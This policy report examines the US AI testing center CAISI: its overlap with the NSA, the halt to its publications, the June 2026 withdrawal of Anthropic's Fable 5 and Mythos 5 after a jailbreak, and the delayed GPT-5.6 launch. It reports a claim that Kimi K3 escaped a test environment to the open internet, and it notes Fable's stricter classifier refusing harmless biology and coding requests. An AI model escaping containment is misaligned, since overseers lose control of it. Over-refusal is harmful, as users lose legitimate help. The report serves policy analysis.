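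President Trump settled part of the dispute on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to share covered models with the government before release.

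NIST's director was one of several officials they had to consult about this process. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon. NIST is not on that second list, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. They were largely right, because CAISI and its predecessor had tested models for hacking ability since 2024. But a classified test does more than repeat an open one, because the NSA can use software flaws that the government has not disclosed, and developers can't train their models on a test they never see.

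The order didn't end the rivalry. Later in June, during a dispute over Anthropic's models, CAISI's director and Cairncross were both holding technical meetings in Washington, Axios reported. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not treating the matter urgently enough. This kind of duplication seems more wasteful than a second set of tests, because a company may not know whose questions it has to answer.

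The NSA's role kept growing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that by late August the agency had a key part in the new voluntary testing program and wanted access to "all" models. The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centers already hold defense contracts and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models.

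The Federation acknowledges that this would take more time and money. Outside assessors could catch errors that the NSA had missed or did not want to find, though a critic of duplication may see their work as yet another layer of testing.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary attributes this to unnamed sources and mentions growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results within the government.

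There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a report that shows which model is best at breaking into computers, or how to get past its safeguards, is useful to criminals as well as defenders. But secrecy can cause duplication, since researchers who can't see a result may spend months reproducing it. If CAISI publishes nothing, taxpayers can't tell whether its tests differ from anyone else's.

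Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on grounds that should appeal to critics who say the institutes harm innovation. In his June 26 letter to Cairncross and White House science director Michael Kratsios, Budd (2026) wrote that America had a "healthy and competitive ecosystem" of AI researchers and evaluators, and that open findings helped it grow. He also credited CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek with helping American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

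Budd wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together, and CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible". He called the NSA's expertise world-class and didn't ask the White House to take cyber testing away from it. He therefore saw private evaluators as a reason to have a government center that shares its findings, while critics think they make such a center unnecessary.

Congress was moving the same way. That week, the Republican-led House Science Committee passed a bill that would establish the center in law at NIST and forbid it to regulate. It would also authorize up to $20 million for the center, according to Transformer, and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers had discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth might conflict with the center's safety work.

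Some publication continued despite the halt. On July 23 the center and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and a few days before the company was due to release the weights. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest American models did so on about 20.

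Anyone could have run the browser tasks, because Carnegie Mellon University had published them. The comparison with American models would have been harder to reproduce, because the institutes tested those models with some of their safeguards turned off to measure their full capabilities. An outsider would need the developers' cooperation to do the same.

Private testing also added information. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet, as outside researchers had reported. The July assessment reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but it did not report an escape.

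Citing press reports, Khanna complained mainly that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party propaganda, though Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to research this and publish "as appropriate". If the reports were right, the center had cut back on one of the few research subjects that had come mainly from the Trump administration.

By November the center was publishing methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for public comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do. The guidance is useful to private evaluators but does not replace the evaluation results.

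### Which bodies can do what

The Energy Department is the strongest alternative to the center for testing AI models for knowledge about weapons. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons and employ many biologists and chemists. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. Its nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in April 2024, four months before US AISI signed an agreement with the company.

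NIST also runs tests outside the center. In July 2026 it launched the program described in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment on data the models have not seen, so they can't score well by memorizing the answers. In the first tasks, models analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to NIST (2026), common data and scoring should help developers.

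AITE and the center both keep some test data secret, but they test for different things. In a March presentation, NIST listed the center's priorities as encouraging the use of American AI, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of these priorities requires a genomics test.

| Function | What the center does | Other bodies able to do it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
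| Cyber testing | Tests American and Chinese models | NSA, CISA, UK AISI, developers, private evaluators | Real overlap, greatest with the NSA since June 2026; secret and open tests partly complement each other |
| Biological and chemical testing | Tests models and helps design benchmarks | Energy Department, Homeland Security, National Institutes of Health, UK AISI, private evaluators | Mostly complementary; gap in leadership, because the June order covers only hacking |
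| Foreign models | Compares Chinese models with American ones | Intelligence agencies, UK AISI, private evaluators | Real overlap on general ability; gap in public findings on propaganda |
| Standards and methods | Drafts voluntary guidance on testing | The rest of NIST, NSA, CISA, industry groups | Mostly complementary |
| Deployment harms | Very little | Sectoral regulators; AITE for a few research tasks | Little overlap; gaps where a regulator lacks technical staff |

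The agencies can cooperate when their roles are clear, as their joint guidance shows. In October 2026 the NSA, the center, CISA and others published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes harmful actions its user never intended, such as breaking into another system during a test (NSA (2026)). This gave companies one set of advice, though each agency could have written its own.

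Foreign models may need more testing than they get. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report on Chinese AI, found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that these models could differ from others in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations might miss. Private rankings of general ability wouldn't reveal such hidden weaknesses.

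Another gap in the new testing program is open-weight models, which the White House had excluded from voluntary security testing by August, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Anyone can test such a model once its weights are public, but by then the developer can't take it back. The center could fill this gap by testing American open-weight models before release, if their developers agreed.

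Some possible duplication has little to do with the center. Trump's order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, although CISA already helps organizations share information about vulnerabilities and fix them. The House Science Committee has passed a bill for a voluntary program in which NIST, in consultation with CISA, would collect reports of flaws in AI systems. Congress would have to define "flaw" carefully to keep companies from reporting the same problem to all three agencies.

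### Britain's division of labor

Britain has the same potential for rivalry, because its National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The cyber centre helps organizations defend themselves, while UK AISI, in the science ministry, tests what AI models can do. Transformer reports that the two work as partners and that UK AISI appears to have more influence across government than CAISI does. It helps that UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

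The UK AI Security Institute's practice also suggests that one institute can publish some findings and keep others secret. In July 2026 it published cyber results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the White House was still restricting what CAISI could release. The institute keeps some of its biology findings secret.

The two countries also repeat some of each other's work. CAISI had already published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, and UK AISI planned to run its own tests on Kimi K3 after their joint assessment. Some of this repetition is worth paying for, because an evaluation is more credible if a second team gets a similar result.

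The United States could not easily copy the British arrangement, because the NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department are all powerful, and three of the president's advisers can disagree about AI for months without anyone settling the dispute. A larger budget for the center would not solve either problem.

### How much of the duplication did the institute cause?

US AISI caused some of the duplication. In 2024 it ran public tests that developers and private groups could have run, and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has continued to compare models on general abilities such as mathematics. The center could replace much of this testing with published results, as long as it still ran enough general tests to check those results and compare models on equal terms.

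The institute also tried to avoid duplication through its TRAINS task force, which let agencies including the NSA and the National Institutes of Health test models together. It invited the security agencies to join during its first year of testing, which counts against critics' claim that it ignored them.

The White House later created the overlap in classified cyber testing. It is unfair to call a body redundant because the president has since given part of its job to another agency. The order also suggests that the administration valued this testing, since it wanted the NSA to do more of it.

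A critic can reply that the NSA should have had the cyber work from the start, which is plausible if skill is the only consideration. But US AISI had signed public agreements with developers by August 2024, and a company with customers around the world may be more willing to give an unreleased model to a standards agency than to a spy agency. The NSA's results would also be less useful to the public, which would rarely see them.

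A sensible division now would give the NSA the tests that need secret vulnerabilities. The center would keep the open cyber tests, the tests of foreign models, and the biological and chemical tests, with help from the Energy Department. Closing the center would save perhaps $15 million a year and end its overlap with the NSA, but another agency would have to take over the biological and chemical tests and the agreements with developers that make them possible.

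## The model releases held back in June 2026, and whether testing causes delay

Critics who say the institutes harm innovation fear that testing models before release delays launches. There was little sign of this in the institutes' first two and a half years. Then, within two weeks in June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another.

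### Testing before 2026

Developers worried about delay from the start. In early 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed UK AISI to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*.

British officials, by contrast, complained that they saw too little before release. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that the leading companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, before anyone had settled what this meant. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials first asked for the models' weights, but the companies would not consider it, and officials then accepted that a chat interface was enough for their tests. The companies agreed not to log the tests. The testers kept classified information out of their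 questions, for instance by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

This arrangement required little of developers. Even so, Politico reported in spring 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given UK AISI access to their next models, and that Anthropic had released a new generation of models in March without UK AISI testing them first. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction.

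Access improved that summer. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release (TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, in which the testers found no significant new risks, according to two of TIME's sources.

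The two institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Neither has said how many days it had for each test, only that access was for a "limited period". US AISI signed its agreement with Anthropic in August, and Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on October 22, so the American testers had less than three months with that model, and probably much less.

The o1 test is the best indication that OpenAI set the timetable. US AISI and UK AISI received an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. Staff had to work around these faults and run the full tests twice. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45% of US AISI's 40 hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved three cryptography problems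 that no other model had solved.

OpenAI had the institutes' initial findings when it released o1 on December 5. The institutes published their report 13 days later, and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions the tests but gives no results. If the testers had been able to delay the launch, they would probably have asked for a version that worked properly. The two institutes acknowledged that a longer evaluation would have supported clearer conclusions.

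OpenAI was also cutting the time for its other safety tests. It had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days with its later o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A government test that has to fit into such a short schedule is unlikely to delay a release.

Some researchers want much more time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets a minimum of 20 business days even for its most basic level of outside access. That would significantly delay each launch unless the developer had other preparations to finish in the meantime. Even if past tests were quick, critics can reasonably worry that the institutes might ask for more time in future.

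No release before June 2026 is known to have waited for an institute, but companies rarely publish the dates they originally planned, so some delays may have gone unnoticed. Companies could launch without a test, as Anthropic did in Britain with Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, even after the events of that summer. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' claim that this was the first time a major model had skipped the British test, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's launch of March 2024. At around the same time, OpenAI let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

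### What happened in June and July 2026

| Date | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone | |
| June 25 | | News emerges that two White House offices have asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
| June 26 | The government lets some American organizations use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI opens a preview for a small group of customers |
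| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | |
| July 7 | | OpenAI announces the public launch |
| July 9 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The Anthropic order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations to use in defending computer systems.

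Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times story reprinted in the Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said that Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable and approved it for launch.

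Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials on June 12. At 5:21 that evening, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a license to let any foreign national use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

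An administration official told Axios that the other company's claim had caused alarm, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. That seems to contradict the report that the department had approved the launch, but the official may have meant the calls on June 12, after the launch. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company was asked that day to take Fable down within 90 minutes. In the same story, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, while the source said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

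They also disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including two from OpenAI and one from China, and all produced the same demonstration.

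Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others could check it. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also expected OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities. The government imposed no controls on OpenAI's models at the time.

Both accounts could seem reasonable partly because of how Fable's safeguards worked. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Since classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A trick that gets one of these borderline requests through has beaten the safeguards, but it may give an attacker nothing useful. A "universal" jailbreak, which gets a whole class of harmful requests through, would be much more serious, and Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable.

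The company has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily they can be turned into an attack, and how easily other people could find them. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first. If the government and the industry had agreed on such a scale before June, officials could at least have debated the score before shutting the model down.

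The order looks stranger given that the institutes routinely got past the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and it stayed on the market. By 2026, models were much better at hacking, so a successful jailbreak mattered more. But Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company that way. Toner agreed that nobody can fully prevent jailbreaks.

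CAISI's known findings supported keeping Fable on the market. The center tested the original safeguards and the improved ones that Anthropic built after the order. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The company is the only source for this, because the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Still, Anthropic had good reason not to misquote a government body on the day the government lifted the controls.

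### The limits on GPT-5.6

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The offices cited security concerns and wanted time to build a framework for testing new models. Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" ability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

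OpenAI agreed, but said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this sort of process should not become the "long-term default". Only a small group of customers could use the three GPT-5.6 models during the preview. Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that OpenAI sent the customers' names to the government and received feedback on them.

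A source told Axios that CAISI tested the model and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. But Transformer wrote that CAISI was only "peripherally involved" in delaying and then approving the launch. Both accounts could be true if CAISI did the technical work and other people made the decisions. Transformer's reporting on Fable supports this, since it found that CAISI's tests had little influence on decisions made by people closer to the president. The White House denied approving anything and said that companies alone decide when to release their models.

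GPT-5.6 is the closest example of a release delayed by an institute's testing. OpenAI announced its public launch only after CAISI's additional testing, and Lutnick had reportedly wanted testing finished first, so critics can fairly count it as evidence that testing causes delay. They have less reason to blame CAISI for the restriction itself, because two White House offices had requested the restriction and no known CAISI finding prompted the request.

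### How many days did the restrictions cost?

A calendar shows how long a restriction lasted. To estimate the delay it caused, someone also has to subtract any time that the company would have spent before a full launch anyway:

net delay = days restricted − days the company would have taken without the restriction

The institute's testing may cause only part of the net delay. The rest may come from fixing the model, negotiating, or waiting for officials to agree with each other.

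| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Days restricted | About 18 | 13 |
| Days the company would have taken anyway | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| Net delay | About 18 | 0 to 13 |
| Part due to CAISI's testing | Probably a few days at most | 0 to 13, and probably less than the net delay |

The delay is easy to calculate for Fable. Anthropic had already launched it and planned to keep selling it, so customers lost access for the whole period it was held back. The American organizations that regained Mythos 5 on June 26 lost about two weeks of access.

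CAISI's share of the delay is harder to estimate because nobody has published the dates of its tests. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix for this kind of problem would take weeks. Anthropic had to review Amazon's report, train a new classifier and have it tested within 18 days. Most of that time must have gone to the fix and the talks, so a few days seems a sensible upper estimate for CAISI's testing.

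Whether the restriction delayed GPT-5.6 depends on what OpenAI would have done on June 26 if nobody had asked it to wait. Roytburg and Nolan reported that people would spend two more weeks attacking the model's safeguards before launch. If OpenAI had always meant to finish this testing first, the restriction caused no delay, since the 14 days of testing would have outlasted it. If OpenAI scheduled the testing only because it had to wait, the restriction caused all 13 days of delay.

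The second reading is slightly more likely. OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, which suggests that it would otherwise have launched more widely that day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that this was not the company's preferred approach. But he also hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later", and the launch met that schedule almost exactly. The true delay is probably closer to 13 days than to zero.

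The hold lasted eight or nine working days, less than half the minimum of 20 that outside researchers recommend, though CAISI may have started testing earlier.

CAISI may also have shortened both restrictions. Officials who feared these models wanted someone to check the safeguards, and they might have taken longer to be satisfied without a technical office that already knew the companies and had working tests. Nobody can measure this, but a critic who blames the whole wait on the center assumes that the White House would have allowed the releases sooner if it had known less about the models.

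Critics who say the institutes harm innovation are right that even a delay of two or three weeks is expensive in this industry, because models go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, so Fable 5 was its newest public model for 84 days. It was unavailable for about 18 of them, or 21%. By comparison, 18 days is about 0.5% of a ten-year drug patent.

### A recall is worse than a delay

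Customers can keep using what they already have when a launch is late, but when a company withdraws a model, those who have built it into their own products need a replacement immediately. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists some of the work involved. Companies had to find every tool that called either model, including tools that switch to the newest version automatically, and check whether foreign employees could still reach the models indirectly. The advice also recommends keeping a record of what they used instead.

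The recall did limited damage because Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and because Anthropic's older models stayed available. A recall after six months would have been far more disruptive.

Better testing before launch should in principle make recalls rarer. If government testers had found Amazon's technique in May, Anthropic could have trained its new classifier before anyone bought the product. But the testers had weeks and either missed the technique or thought it unimportant, and Fable's apparent approval did not protect it. If companies can pass the government's tests and still lose their product within days, they have less reason to volunteer for them. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* complains similarly of unpredictability and points out that the government published no criteria and gave no notice.

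### Costs that release dates miss

Government testing takes up companies' staff time. Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington after the order, and OpenAI's experts stayed there during the GPT-5.6 tests. Anthropic has since promised to assign staff to work alongside government testers and to provide computing power for their research. Neither company has said how many people were involved. If it took ten engineers two weeks, that would be 100 days of work. This would be a small share of OpenAI's staff time, but it would occupy everyone at a five-person startup for a month.

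Companies would have done some of this work anyway. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. There is no sign that an institute told it to, so critics should not count that cost against the institutes.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. The security news site CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable even harder to use for defending computer systems. After Fable returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. User complaints are unreliable evidence about a model's quality, but Anthropic had said that the new classifier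 would cause more false alarms.

Blocking legitimate requests may well do more harm than the 18-day delay, because a classifier that wrongly blocks one request in a hundred keeps doing so until somebody improves it. If Anthropic is right that Amazon's technique was harmless, users are putting up with these errors for very little extra safety. But the officials behind the order demanded the fix, and CAISI only tested it.

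**Small developers.** There is no documented case of a small company deciding not to build an advanced model because it couldn't afford the testing, though this could happen. CAISI's known testing agreements with American developers are with five of the richest companies in the world, and neither institute can make a startup sign one. The export order probably affected more small businesses as customers than as developers, since a ten-person firm that used Fable had to find a substitute, like its other users.

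### What the tests found in return

The best-documented benefits came from tests that caused no known delay: CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which was already on sale, and UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI responded to UK AISI's findings by changing its products, policy enforcement and classifier training. UK AISI had unusually deep access, including to versions of the models that would not refuse requests and to the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger.

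The benefit of holding back GPT-5.6 is less clear. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). He did not list the changes, and he had good reason to flatter officials who might delay his next model.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how bad the undiscovered flaws are. As an invented example, suppose that each day of delay costs $10 million and that a 13-day test has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a serious flaw the company would have missed. The test is worth its $130 million cost only if fixing such a flaw prevents more than $2.6 billion of harm. A flaw that let criminals disrupt a national payment system could easily do that much damage. What Amazon found, as Anthropic describes it, would do far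 less. People who disagree about how dangerous the models are will therefore disagree about whether two weeks is too long, even if they agree on what happened.

The case for delaying a release is also weaker if testers could find the same flaws without a delay. OpenAI could have given CAISI the same version of GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's own testers were still working on it. Anthropic has promised "expanded early access" to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and if the government starts its tests early enough, they need not delay the release. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether this works, because the administration has not published its testing framework. Organizations from the left and the right have asked it to, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

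### Has any of this chilled innovation?

Fear of government action chills innovation when it leads people to abandon projects or never start them. This effect is hard to observe, but it should leave some evidence, such as canceled models, investors who cite the risk, or customers who switch to foreign suppliers.

So far the evidence is almost entirely predictions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, thought the order undermined the government's program for exporting American AI because it showed that Washington was willing to "arbitrarily and abruptly" cut off foreign customers (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). The R Street Institute argued that other countries now had a reason to build their own models or find other partners.

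These arguments are plausible, because a European hospital that lost access to a model overnight would be sensible to keep a second supplier. But neither Ball nor R Street identified a customer who had left, and both were writing about export controls. A foreign buyer's fear of another sudden ban is weak evidence about the effect of CAISI's pre-launch tests.

Releases since then don't suggest that the restrictions discouraged developers in general. SpaceX's AI division and Meta both released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6. By mid-September, Anthropic had released two more models and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. But companies might have released more without the restrictions, and projects already under way in June would probably have continued regardless. Any discouraging effect on new companies or long-term investment would take longer to appear.

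## The June 2026 executive order and the fear of licensing

People who fear that government testing will turn into licensing usually describe a series of small steps. Officials ask developers to let them test new models and promise that anyone may refuse. Once the biggest companies have agreed, refusing starts to look suspicious, and customers and legislators come to expect the test. A company that wants federal contracts, or just the goodwill of officials who could make trouble for it, then can't realistically refuse. In the end, companies wait until officials are satisfied before releasing a model, even if no law requires it.

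This argument is hard to refute because a critic can treat every new test as another step toward licensing. But governments can also loosen requirements. In January 2025, President Trump repealed Biden's requirement that developers of certain powerful models report their safety tests. US AISI survived, so for more than a year the government tested models while requiring less of developers than before.

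### Warnings before 2026

Some people were openly asking for licensing in 2023, so critics didn't need to predict a drift toward it. In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Jade Leung, who later became UK AISI's chief technology officer, co-wrote the paper.

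The programmer and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard answered the paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI, where the harm is real and someone is clearly responsible, and he warned against "a cure which is worse than the disease". He also feared that requiring licenses for AI models would concentrate power in a few hands. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) described the same worry about "burdensome licensing regimes" and proposed regulating large developers as companies instead of their models one at a time.

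Senator Ted Cruz came closest to making the step-by-step argument in November 2024, when he predicted that US AISI's voluntary guidance on misuse would act as a regulatory framework. No agency is known to have made that guidance binding, and the pressure on developers came from other sources.

### From the first agreements to a postponed order

For a long time after US AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, there was little sign of a drift toward licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier company. Google, Meta and xAI kept releasing models without one, and no official is known to have punished them for it.

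This changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalled someone from the national security world telling him that "no one cared about AI until Mythos". CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. By then the White House was also considering an executive order to create a working group of officials and technology executives to examine possible procedures, including a government review of new models (Zvi Mowshowitz, *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*).

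A later draft invited developers to give the government access to new models 90 days before public launch. Trump postponed the signing hours before the ceremony because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and thought it might hold America back in competing with China. According to The Washington Times (2026), opponents reportedly included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order. Companies reportedly worried about product schedules and whether they could still share models with allied governments that ran their own tests.

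Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, cut the period to 30 days. In *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, Mowshowitz approved of the change because 90 days was longer than a product cycle.

### What section 3 does

Section 3 of the order sets up the testing program. Under clause (a), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", but the order does not define the threshold.

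Clause (b) describes voluntary steps for developers. They can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners", with protections for their trade secrets. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen their defenses.

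The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release, as many accounts describe it. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else does. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in a limited preview that summer. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then held a 13-day preview, officials would first see the model 43 days before the public. This would not necessarily delay the launch by 43 days, because the developer could finish its own tests in the meantime.

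Clause (c), which is meant to reassure critics, provides that the section cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Clause (c) limits only how people may interpret section 3, so it does not stop the government from requiring a license under another law. Section 5 preserves departments' existing legal powers. It also provides that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer that thought officials had violated clause (c) could not sue on that basis.

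Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about how much pressure the order would put on companies. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that, after "a brief flirtation" with licensing, the administration still had little interest in regulating the industry. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* said the order stopped short of requiring approval but seemed intended to achieve something similar through voluntary participation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it created lasting machinery. Mowshowitz predicted that any company with a relevant model would take part "if you know what is good for you".

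### Ball's informal license and the White House's reply

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

On the day of the OpenAI launch, Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had established "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He complained that nobody knew how to get the license, because he thought even the administration didn't know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Roytburg and Nolan also quoted Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who thought the government was turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime".

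Ball objected to power without published rules, which can hurt a company that has cooperated fully. Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable before launch and still lost it for 18 days. Ball did not object to early testing itself. With an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, he had described a "kick the tires" period in which officials could see how capable a model was and prepare the government's own systems for it (AEI's *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI*).

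When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for the full launch of GPT-5.6, a White House official disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, citing clause (c) and describing all the testing and meetings as voluntary.

This was legally correct about OpenAI. The government had sent the company a request, and no known statute or order would have made it illegal to launch on June 26. But it was not true of Anthropic, which had needed a license that same month. That requirement came from export rules, so clause (c) did not help Anthropic.

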